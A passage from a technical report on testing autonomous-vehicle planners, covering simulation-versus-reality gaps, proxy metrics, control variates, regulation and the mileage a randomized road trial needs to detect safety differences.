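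Comparing two planners requires one such table for each. Suppose planner A fails 20 of 100 scenarios in simulation and 40 in the physical test, while planner B fails 10 in simulation and 20 in the physical test. The simulation produces only half as many failures as the physical test, but both show that B is safer and fails half as often as A. If B instead failed 45 scenarios in the physical test, choosing the planner with fewer simulated failures would mean choosing the less safe one.

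### A pedestrian dummy on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early matched test with a real automated car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of it, hesitated partway and walked on. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of the site and varied when the dummy set off, how far it walked before hesitating, and how long it hesitated. They then picked representative safe and unsafe cases from the simulation and repeated them on the track.

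Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. The other 37.5% were false alarms. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and the other 6.7% were missed failures.

The smallest counts that produce these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If those were the counts, the 95% intervals would run from about 24% to 91% for the failures and from 68% to nearly 100% for the passes.

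A missed-failure rate of 6.7% can still leave most physical failures undetected, because cars pass most simulated scenarios. Suppose a car fails 10 of 1,000 scenarios in simulation and passes 990. At the track test's rates, about 6 of the 10 failures would recur in physical tests, and about 66 of the 990 passes would become failures. The simulator would have found 6 of the 72 physical failures. The actual share missed would probably be smaller, because most of the 990 would be routine drives rather than variations on a hesitating pedestrian.

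The dummy followed the same script in both settings, so this test covered the car's sensing, timing and movement but not how a person would react to the car. Fremont and colleagues also found that repeated simulations of the same case differed slightly because the driving software didn't behave identically each time.

### Four ways to run the same scenario

A more recent experiment separates the causes of disagreement. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, in four ways:

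- **Simulation:** the car, its sensors and the track are all virtual.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a real car moves around the real track, but its software receives only simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its real sensors, and software inserts virtual obstacles into the data.
- **Reality:** everything is physical.

They tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed commands. The modular system finds obstacles with a depth sensor and passes them to a separate planner. The table shows failures, meaning that the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

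| Track and system | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

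On the hard track, the simulator ranked the two systems in the wrong order. The modular system performed perfectly in simulation and the end-to-end system very badly, but in reality the modular system failed half its runs and the end-to-end system failed none. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator showed no difference between them, but in reality only the end-to-end system failed. The real samples are small, and chance alone would produce a gap like the one on the hard track about one time in ten. Even so, these results are a direct reason not to assume that the system that is safer in simulation will also be safer in reality.

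The researchers then gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the system completed all eight runs on the hard track in both simulation and reality. The failures that did not show up in simulation therefore came from perception, which Li and Okhrin assumed to be reliable when they tested EthicAR.

Errors in the simulated car's movement mattered less. Given identical steering commands, the virtual car's left-turn circle was 45% too tight, but when the planner had the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 metres. A controller that keeps correcting the car's path can compensate for a lot of steering error, but not for an obstacle the car hasn't detected.

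Two planners that share the same sensors and perception software are less likely to reverse their ranking between simulation and reality than these two systems, one of which relied on a camera and the other on a depth sensor. The tracks also had no moving traffic, and the simulator's graphics were fairly basic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree.

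The modular system's results also show why testers need repeated runs. The system failed four of eight real attempts at the same track. Even in a perfect simulator, where it would have the same 50% chance of failure, the outcome of a single run would match that of a given real run only half the time. For scenarios like this, testers should compare failure rates instead of the outcomes of single runs.

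### What 235 studies compared

Lambertenghi also led the October 2026 review of research on the reality gap. Of its 235 studies, 132 make a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but most of this evidence isn't about safety. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 107 studies that compare sensor data or perception, 96 that compare driving behaviour such as speed or path, and only 34 that report a safety outcome. Crash rates appear in 26 studies. Only 12 studies aim to make simulated pedestrians or other vulnerable road users more realistic.

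In the review's lists, only 13 studies appear under both matched comparisons and crash rates. Three of them, including the test with the pedestrian dummy, used a full-size vehicle. Only two of the 13 also worked on the realism of vulnerable road users, and neither used a full-size vehicle. These counts may overstate how many studies compared simulated crashes with real ones, because a study can match one quantity, such as speed, and report crashes from simulation alone.

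Other researchers can't easily reuse the existing comparisons, because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other test material.

### Why similar images don't settle the matter

Researchers often judge a simulator by how closely its images resemble real ones. In the small-car experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured this with several scores, including structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. In the obstacle tests, fully simulated images scored 0.21 and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Mixed reality also reproduced the real failures best, so visual realism can matter.

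But tests with the simulated images led to the right conclusion on the easy track and the wrong one on the hard track. A similarity score compares only the images, while the conclusion also depends on how the driving system responds to them and how much room for error the situation leaves.

An average over a whole image can also hide differences in small but important objects. A distant cyclist might cover 30 by 60 pixels, less than 0.1% of a 1920 by 1080 image. Deleting the cyclist would barely change the average difference between the images.

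Some important simulation errors don't appear in the images. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² for a fallen cyclist 10.5 metres ahead and stops after 10 metres. If the real sensors deliver the same images 0.1 seconds later than the simulated ones, the real car travels another metre before braking and hits the cyclist at 2.2 m/s.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing in one experiment whether a difference in sensor data changes the driving and whether that change alters the verdict. Only 61 of the 235 studies in their review measured at least two of the four kinds of outcome they looked for (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety), and three measured all four.

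### Predicting driving from cheaper scores

Matched tests are expensive, so developers want a score that costs less to obtain and predicts how well a planner drives. Two recent studies measured how well such scores correlate with closed-loop simulation results.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 versions of a driving network in the CARLA simulator. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for up to eight planners on the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive benchmarks.

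| Study | Sample | Cheap score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Share of errors that cross a fixed threshold | 0.22 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Share of errors large relative to the expert's action | 0.56 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Errors weighted by the network's uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Distance from the recorded path | −0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
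| Wang and colleagues | 8 | Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | Combined NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

(The first study correlates scores and the second correlates rankings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A negative value is the expected direction for distance from the recorded path, because a smaller distance is better.)

The correlation of 0.90 is high, but it comes from only eight planners, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. For the collision score, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data give little indication of whether the score predicts anything. The larger sample of 82 consists of variants of one design, some of them the same network saved at different points in training, so it provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

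Both studies also predict a "driving score", which is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. This score isn't a measure of safety. Under one of Bench2Drive's two sets of rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, and driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70 each time. Two penalties for slowness (0.49) therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

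This matters for cautious planners such as SafeDrive, which had the best results of the eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because the rules they used for this comparison score speed separately and allow more time.

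The planners' collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, which the researchers describe as a ceiling effect. But the lowest-scoring planner fell 2.2 points short of a perfect score, more than four times the highest-scoring planner's shortfall of 0.5. That difference can be most of what city officials want to know, even if it is too small to affect a leaderboard.

Neither study shows that an easily computed score predicts how a full-size car will drive. The Bench2Drive results come from simulation. Aich and colleagues tested small vehicles in the real world. One drove indoors among traffic lights and mechanical toys that crossed its path, and the other drove on a pedestrian plaza. The uncertainty-weighted score worked best indoors, but on the plaza a plain average of control errors correlated better with the driving score.

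A score can correlate well with closed-loop simulation, and simulation with road results, without the score correlating well with road results. For example, if a score that takes little compute has a correlation of 0.9 with closed-loop simulation, and closed-loop simulation has a correlation of 0.7 with road results, the score's correlation with road results could be anything from 0.32 to 0.94.

Easily computed scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one planner. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which errors on recorded data tracked closed-loop failures within one family of designs, but not across families. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, recommends comparing planners only on results from the same kind of test.

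### A real car among virtual road users

Mixed tests are a compromise between simulation and full physical testing. A real car can brake for a virtual child, so testers can repeat a dangerous encounter without risking anyone's life. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 28 studies that use vehicle-in-the-loop testing with a car that really drives, and 21 that use mixed reality. Feng and colleagues' test-track runs among virtual vehicles were also mixed tests.

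In the small-car experiment, mixed reality matched the number of real failures in all six combinations of track and system. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing reproduced only two of the modular system's four failures on the hard track, and those two occurred in different places. It also kept all five of the end-to-end system's false alarms. Using a real car therefore isn't enough to reproduce real failures reliably if the sensor data are still artificial.

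Mixed reality needs precise alignment between the virtual and real scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues tracked the car with motion-capture cameras accurate to less than a millimetre, which would be hard to reproduce on a city street. Even so, alignment worsened with distance, which matters because a full-size car has to detect a cyclist from tens of metres away. For pairs of obstacles, the overlap between where the virtual objects appeared and where real ones would have appeared fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres.

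A model still generates the virtual people in such tests, so they have all the problems of simulated road users. One study in the review gets around this by putting a real pedestrian into the virtual scene. The pedestrian's reactions are real, although people may take more risks with a car that can't hurt them.

### Using simulation to sharpen a road estimate

Even an inaccurate simulator can make a road test more precise, as long as its errors are consistent. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies an old statistical technique called control variates to driving and to a four-legged robot.

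Suppose a car drives 100 scenarios on the road, with an average loss of 12. Engineers simulate the same 100 scenarios and get an average loss of 9. They then simulate 10,000 more scenarios from the same kind of traffic and get an average of 7. The 100 road scenarios were apparently harder than usual, by 2 points on the simulator's scale. If a point in simulation corresponds to 0.8 points on the road, the corrected estimate of the average road loss is 12 − 0.8 × (9 − 7) = 10.4.

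The simulator's own estimate, 7, is much too low. This does no harm, because the correction uses only the difference between two simulated averages, so a constant error cancels out. In general,

$$\hat\mu = \bar F - b\,(\bar G - \bar G'),$$

where $\bar F$ is the average loss in the road runs, $\bar G$ is the simulated average for the same scenarios, and $\bar G'$ is the average for the extra simulated scenarios. With $n$ paired runs and $k$ extra simulated ones, the best choice of $b$ gives the variance

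$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real losses in the paired runs. With ample simulation, $k/(k+n)$ is close to 1, and the variance shrinks by the factor $1 - \rho^2$:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance left | Paired road runs that replace 1,000 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 910 |
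| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 190 |

A correlation of 0.7 thus halves the amount of road testing needed, while a correlation of 0.3 hardly reduces it. Improving on these figures requires a simulator that tracks reality more closely, rather than more simulation.

The extra scenarios must come from the same mix of traffic as the road runs. If engineers instead used handmade emergencies with an average simulated loss of 15, the "corrected" estimate would be 12 − 0.8 × (9 − 15) = 16.8. The correction allows for errors in how dangerous the simulator makes each scenario, but it requires each kind of scenario to be as common in the extra set as in the road runs.

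Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict the road result from the simulated result and features of the scenario, which can raise the correlation. But pairs used to train the model can't also go into the estimate. Suppose engineers have 200 pairs with a correlation of 0.6 and spend half of them on training, which raises the correlation to 0.7. The variance of the estimate then rises from 0.64/200 = 0.0032 to 0.51/100 = 0.0051 (in units of $\text{Var}(F)$). Training would lower the variance only if it raised the correlation above about 0.82. Luo and colleagues' condition for a net gain leaves out this loss of pairs, so it is too lenient unless the training data come from elsewhere.

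### Why rare crashes make the correlation hard to estimate

Control variates estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues note that tail measures need separate attention. Testers can partly apply the method to CVaR, because once they fix the cutoff in the CVaR formula, the average excess above it is an ordinary average. But the excess is zero in nearly every run, as is the number of crashes.

When crashes are rare both on the road and in simulation, their correlation is approximately

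$$\rho \approx \frac{p_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{p_{\text{road}}\;p_{\text{sim}}}},$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the chance that an encounter ends in a crash in both settings. If the two crash rates are equal, $\rho$ is simply the share of road crashes that the simulator reproduces. Nobody can estimate that share without road crashes.

If one encounter in 10,000 ends in a crash, 10,000 paired encounters have a 37% chance of producing no road crashes, in which case the correlation can't be calculated. If there is exactly one crash on the road and one in simulation, the estimated correlation is 1 if they happen in the same encounter and about 0 if they don't.

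Observing 20 road crashes would take about 200,000 paired encounters. Even then, an estimated correlation of 0.7 would have a margin of about 0.2 either way, so the remaining variance could be anywhere from 19% to 75%. Simulation would also be less necessary by that point, because 20 crashes alone give the crash rate to within about 22% (one standard error), and a correlation of 0.7 would improve this only to 16%.

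False alarms lower the correlation further. Suppose a simulator reproduces every road crash but also produces nine false crashes for each real one. Its crash rate is ten times too high, so the correlation is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and about 90% of the variance remains. Traffic simulators that produce too many collisions, like those Hu and colleagues tested, could easily have this problem.

Crashes are rare, so testers can instead compare a measure that every encounter provides, such as the shortest time to collision. A few hundred matched pairs are enough for a reasonable estimate of the correlation between the simulated and real values. But a simulator can reproduce ordinary braking behind cyclists very well and still contain no distracted drivers, so a high correlation in everyday encounters may not hold for crashes.

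### What regulators ask of a simulator

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's guidelines for assessing automated vehicles, known as NATM, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. Under the guidelines, developers should also justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared.

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) includes a credibility assessment for simulation tools. It covers what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. That list doesn't include a minimum for how often simulated and physical tests must reach the same verdict.

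Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers but doesn't approve them, also accepts some virtual testing. Its protocol requires developers to qualify the simulation model and verify it with physical tests, but it permits idealised perception within set procedures. Idealised perception is reasonable for a narrowly defined test, but for a claim about city traffic it would leave out the errors that caused the modular small car to fail.

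Lambertenghi and colleagues consider it an open question which physical comparisons are enough to support a given claim, and how the remaining uncertainty should affect approval. They want benchmarks that report all four combinations of simulated and physical verdicts and separate routine scenarios from borderline ones.

Approval rules are also meant for deciding whether one vehicle is safe enough, and a simulator that exaggerates every danger can still support a cautious approval. But a city choosing between two driving planners needs to know that the simulator doesn't favour one of them, so the matched tests have to include both.

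## Designing a field evaluation that could settle the question

A track test can't include a city's impatient drivers, and it is far too short to include rare crashes. To find out whether a new planner lowers tail risk in a city, someone has to run it there in ordinary service, alongside the planner it would replace. The design below assumes a company with a large driverless fleet and two versions of its software that differ only in the planner. It has five steps:

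1. Record what the simulator predicts for the road.
2. Fix the outcomes, the number of miles and the rules for stopping early.
3. Each day, assign the old or new version to each car at random.
4. Count the outcomes without knowing which version each car was running.
5. Compare the result with the prediction.

### Recording the prediction

The developer should give the prediction to an outside body before the road trial begins. Otherwise engineers could adjust the simulator to match the road results.

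The prediction has to be about something people can observe on a street. A risk score is unsuitable because the car would calculate it from its own estimates, which may be wrong. A usable prediction would be "30% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in this city, and certainly between 20% and 40% fewer", with separate predictions for conflicts and for each group of road users.

This may seem to leave out tail risk, but for real harm the tail and the average move together. Let the loss $X$ be the harm that a trip causes. Far more than 95% of trips harm nobody, so all the harm falls within the worst 5% of trips, and

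$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{0.05}.$$

If the new planner reduces average harm per trip by 30%, CVaR also falls by 30%. A crash count can't replace harm here because it counts a crash that causes a bruise the same as one that causes a death, so the plan should include a second total that weights each crash by its severity.

### Why human drivers are the wrong comparison

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, and describes this as measuring its effect on the status quo. A city needs that comparison to decide whether to allow driverless cars, but the comparison is little help in choosing between two planners. Suppose the old planner causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers and the new one 75% fewer. The new planner then causes 25% more injuries than the old one, although both look excellent compared with human drivers.

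Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because separating them by release would reduce statistical power. It relies on separate tests to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

Comparing the fleet before and after an update is better, but the weather, the streets served and the rest of the software may change at the same time. Random assignment deals with all of these. *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (2021) describes a workable method for ordinary cars, in which a car sends its identification number to a server when it starts and the server replies with the car's group. A robotaxi could do the same each morning before leaving its depot.

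If the server gives each version to half the cars at every depot every day, both versions drive in the same weather, on the same streets and at the same hours on average. Each car also switches between versions from day to day, so a car with a badly aligned sensor affects both. The software that sends cars to passengers must not take the version into account. If a car returns to the old planner after a fault, its remaining miles that day should still count towards the new planner, because the fault is part of the new planner's effect.

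The trial will probably last more than a year, and no company will leave its software unchanged for that long. The company running the trial can update perception, maps and everything else in both groups at once, as long as the difference between the planners stays the same.

### When to stop

The plan should set a total number of crashes and end the trial when the fleet reaches it. Someone who checks the data five times and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between identical planners. Statisticians avoid this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks.

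The rule for harm should be easier to trigger. If the two versions are equally safe and drive equally far, each new crash is equally likely to involve either one. The chance that 15 or more of the first 20 crashes involve the new version is then about 2%, so that result would be a good reason to pause. A single crash can also be reason enough to pause if it reveals a fault that would recur.

### When both versions share a street

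A serious weakness of random assignment by vehicle and day is that people on the street can't tell the versions apart. In the earlier example, a planner that was a tenth as likely to hit someone who stepped out reduced collisions by only 50%, because people stepped out five times as often. With half the cars on each version, people might step out three times as often in front of both. The trial would then show 90% fewer collisions with the new planner, rather than 50%, because both versions face the same pedestrians.

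The versions also affect each other directly. If a car with the new planner stays behind a cyclist, a car with the old planner may get stuck behind it. Any crash risk from the queue then counts against both versions. Both versions also share the remote workers who assist the cars.

Assigning one version of the planner to a whole district for months at a time means that people there encounter only that version and have time to adapt to it. This takes more miles than assigning versions by vehicle-day, because districts differ in ways unrelated to the planner. A sensible evaluation would use both methods, with vehicle-days to measure the immediate effect and districts to measure adaptation.

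### How many miles

Crash counts vary by chance roughly as a Poisson distribution does, with a variance equal to the expected count. Let $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ be the crash rates per million miles with the old and new planners. To detect the difference, each version must drive

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

million miles. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the first $z$ is 1.96. For 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the second is 0.84.

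Take a starting rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, an insurance institute's figure for Waymo that Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. A 30% reduction gives $\lambda_1 = 0.896$, so

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2.176}{0.384^2} \approx 116.$$

Each version needs to drive about 116 million miles, over which the old planner would have about 148 crashes and the new one about 104. Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, testing both versions would take the entire fleet about 13 months.

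Injuries take much longer. In 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted seven crashes that injured a pedestrian and nine that injured a cyclist. The table shows what a 30% reduction would require at current rates:

| Outcome | Rate per million miles | Miles for each version | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 116 million | 1.1 years |
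| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 221 million | 2.1 years |
| Crash injuring a cyclist | 0.033 | 4.5 billion | 43 years |
| Crash injuring a pedestrian | 0.026 | 5.7 billion | 55 years |

The pedestrian rate is uncertain because it comes from seven crashes. Across its 95% interval, each version would need to drive between 2.8 and 14 billion miles. No trial of practical length could directly detect a 30% reduction in pedestrian injuries, although protecting pedestrians is one of the main reasons to build an ethics-weighted planner.

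Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*. They found that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 65 million miles for reported crashes, 161 million for reported injuries and 11 billion for deaths. The 65 million miles can't be compared directly with the 116 million for a larger improvement, because Kalra and Paddock compare one fleet with a human crash rate that they treat as known exactly, and they test only for an improvement.

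Kalra and Paddock's formula would require 38 million miles for the 30% reduction here, compared with 232 million for both versions together. Driving the second version doubles the total. Chance variation in the old planner's own crashes multiplies it by a further 2.4, and testing for a change in either direction multiplies it by 1.3. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that treating the human rate as uncertain would require more miles.

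Assigning districts raises the total again. If true crash rates vary between blocks of driving with a standard deviation of $k$ times the average, and each block contains $m$ million miles, the requirement grows by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{k^2\,m\,(\lambda_0^2 + \lambda_1^2)}{\lambda_0 + \lambda_1}.$$

With $k = 0.25$, using blocks of half a million miles raises the required mileage from 116 million to only 120 million. Using blocks of 10 million miles, which might each cover a large district for several months, raises it to 197 million. Short blocks require fewer total miles, but they give people little time to learn how the new planner behaves.

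A trial only large enough to confirm the direction of the effect is too small to estimate its size precisely. With 148 and 104 crashes, the estimated reduction is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from 10% to 45%. Narrowing it to about 20% to 39% would require about 409 million miles for each version, or nearly four years of the fleet's driving. Control variates could reduce the required mileage, but only if simulated and real crashes are strongly correlated.

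### Substitutes for crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes. In a London study described in Road Safety GB's *Cycling 'near misses' worst at rush hour* (2025), 60 cyclists recorded 94 near misses and no crashes in 317 hours of commuting. If near misses occurred once in every 1,000 miles, detecting a 30% reduction would take about 148,000 miles of driving with each version. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week could cover that distance for both versions in about half a day, but a trial should still run through different seasons.

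It is hard to know whether fewer near misses mean fewer injuries. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions for a good substitute for crashes: it should have similar causes to crashes, and it should be common in the same circumstances as they are. For a trial of planners, injuries must also fall when a new planner lowers the substitute. Konrad, Dabiri and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found no definitive validation of the link between conflicts and crashes, even in natural traffic.

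#### Conflicts

According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), no single conflict measure works everywhere. Ordinary time to collision suits one car following another, and a two-dimensional version also covers crossing paths. Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, suits crossings and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. It can be calculated only after the encounter ends, which is not a drawback in a trial.

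The most relevant evidence comes from *Validation of surrogate measures of safety* (Johnsson, Laureshyn and Dágostino, 2021). The researchers filmed cyclists and turning vehicles at nine Scandinavian junctions with traffic lights, and compared the conflicts with the number of crashes expected from a model of 166 similar junctions. Both time to collision and post-encroachment time were related to expected crashes. But busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, and the researchers suspect that the number of encounters may explain the relationship. After they accounted for that number, time to collision with a threshold of 3 to 4 seconds worked best.

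A planner can reduce its conflict count without improving safety by staying just outside the definition of a conflict. If a conflict is a time to collision below 2 seconds, the planner can let many encounters reach 2.1 seconds. It can also pass a cyclist on a parallel path with 20 centimetres to spare, which doesn't count as a conflict because the time to collision is infinite. Reporting the full distribution of times to collision, along with the closest distance, would reveal both behaviours.

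Measurement can also favour one version, because a car that never detects a cyclist records no conflict with that cyclist. Roadside laser scanners, which cover up to about 100 metres, would observe both versions with the same equipment. Salah and colleagues warn that hidden road users and mixed-up identities can make the scanners' recorded paths too unstable for counting conflicts, but these errors would affect both versions about equally at the same junction.

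#### Hard braking

Li, Shahane and colleagues compared hard braking, recorded through a phone-based navigation system, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and lanes. The relationship was more than ten times as strong in Virginia as in California. If their model uses natural logarithms, halving the hard-braking rate is associated with 15% fewer crashes in Virginia and about 1% fewer in California. Evaluators therefore can't convert a fall in hard braking into a number of crashes avoided without local evidence of how the two are related.

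The study also compares roads, while the trial compares planners on the same roads. A short merge between two freeways causes both hard braking and crashes, but a driver who brakes hard there may avoid a crash by doing so. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a strong correlation at eight junctions with traffic lights, but only for rear-end crashes, so the correlation is little evidence about pedestrians.

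The easiest way to lower a count of hard-braking events is to brake less hard, even in an emergency. Suppose a car at 10 m/s has 12 metres in which to stop for a child, and the threshold for hard braking is 4 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in 8.3 metres but counts as an event, while braking at 3 m/s² doesn't count, even though the car hits the child at 5.3 m/s.

#### Passing distance to cyclists

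*A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports that drivers left an average of 169 centimetres when passing a bicycle fitted with measuring equipment. A third of the passes were closer than 5 feet (152 centimetres), and the closest was 88 centimetres. The trial could collect similar data from bicycles, without relying on the cars. For *ProxiCycle* (2025), Breda, Chen and colleagues built a sensor that fits into a handlebar, and 15 cyclists used it for two months to map close passes across a city.

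The evidence that wider passes prevent injuries to cyclists is disappointing. NHTSA reviews research on American laws that set a minimum passing distance. At observed sites in Michigan, drivers left more room under a 5-foot law than under a 3-foot law or none, and enforcement campaigns in two cities also widened passes. Yet Nehiba (2018), using 18,534 cyclist deaths, found no significant safety benefit from such laws, and another study found only a temporary drop in crashes. Perhaps the laws changed ordinary passes but had little effect on the drunk or distracted drivers who cause many serious crashes. If so, these results are weaker evidence against wider passes by a planner, which controls every pass its car makes.

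NHTSA also notes that no study of these laws had examined speed while passing. A planner could leave 20 centimetres more room on every pass but drive 20 km/h faster, or gain that room by moving closer to oncoming traffic. The trial should also record speed and the gap on the other side of the car.

### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory, the method used in the Leeds study, weights near misses by how close they came to a crash. The expected number of crashes is the number of conflicts beyond the chosen threshold multiplied by $R$, the share of those conflicts expected to end in a crash according to the fitted curve.

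This can reverse the verdict from a simple count. Suppose the old planner has 10,000 conflicts with a time to collision below 2 seconds, and the new one has 5,000. Both fits have a scale of 0.4, but the shape is −0.15 for the old planner and −0.10 for the new one:

| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts below 2 seconds | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share expected to end in a crash | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
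| Expected crashes | 1.0 | 4.9 |

The new planner has eliminated mild conflicts but kept or added some very close ones. A conflict count would show a 50% improvement, while the extrapolation predicts nearly five times as many crashes.

Making that distinction requires a lot of data. The standard error of the shape parameter is roughly 0.9 divided by the square root of the number of conflicts. With 300 conflicts it is about 0.05, which is as large as the difference between the planners in the table. With 5,000 it is about 0.013.

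The detailed results from Leeds are also a reason for caution. When Liu and colleagues fitted each run of the learned traffic model separately and averaged the predictions, all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals for their real crash rates. When they pooled the runs before fitting, only three did. For one junction that averaged one crash a year, the first method predicted 1.79 and the second 0.01. The intervals were also wide (0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year for that junction), so falling within them was a fairly easy test.

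If crashes are predicted from a curve fitted to well-managed near misses, a planner could lower its predicted crashes just by handling ordinary close encounters more smoothly. It might still fail to detect one pedestrian in a million. Those failures may go from no conflict to a collision in under a second, so the curve would not account for them.

The trial can test these substitutes. Analysts should record how many crashes each one predicts for each version before they see the real counts. If conflicts predict the difference in vehicle crashes well, there is somewhat more reason to trust them on pedestrian injuries.

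### Risk to each group

An overall reduction could still leave pedestrians or cyclists worse off, as it did in Wei and Wang's simulations. The trial therefore needs an outcome and a measure of exposure for each group:

| Group | Exposure | Outcomes to count |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants | Miles with passengers on board | Injuries, including falls during sudden braking |
| People in other vehicles | Vehicles following, crossing or meeting the car | Crashes and conflicts, with or without contact |
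| Pedestrians | People about to cross the car's path | Injuries, conflicts and failures to yield |
| Cyclists | Cyclists that the car approaches | Injuries, conflicts, passing distance and speed |

Miles driven are a poor measure of how often a car encounters pedestrians and cyclists, since a mile of freeway may contain none and a mile of city centre may contain hundreds. In *A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety* (2021), Johnsson and two co-authors found a strong correlation between the number of encounters and both of the conflict measures they studied at six Danish and Dutch junctions. Conflicts per mile may therefore mostly reflect how many pedestrians and cyclists the car met.

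The trial should also measure exposure in a unit that the planner can't change. Suppose each version comes up behind 100 cyclists. The old planner overtakes 80 and has two conflicts, while the new one overtakes 20 and has one. The new planner has twice the conflict rate per overtaking manoeuvre (5% against 2.5%) but half the rate per cyclist approached (1% against 2%), which is the fairer comparison. If a planner chooses routes with fewer cyclists, the trial should also report conflicts per trip, because avoiding encounters benefits the cyclists too.

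The trial needs a record for every injured person, which existing crash reports won't fully provide. According to Waymo, the federal reports on automated vehicles give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that badly hurts a driver and slightly hurts a cyclist appears as one serious case.

The evaluation also needs to count nearby crashes in which nothing touches the ego vehicle. Waymo reasonably leaves these out of its human comparison because police data don't count vehicles that nothing hit. But if a driver swings out around a cautious car and hits someone coming the other way, the car's caution has shifted risk to those two people. If the new planner reduced contact crashes from 148 to 104 but nearby crashes without contact rose from 20 to 50, the total would fall from 168 to 154, or 8% instead of 30%.

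It is usually hard to tell whether a car caused a crash that it didn't touch, but random assignment removes the need to judge each case. Analysts can count every crash within, say, 100 metres of a trial car, using roadside sensors and police reports as well as the car's own recordings. Crashes unrelated to the cars will occur about equally often near both versions, so a clear excess near one is evidence of its effect.

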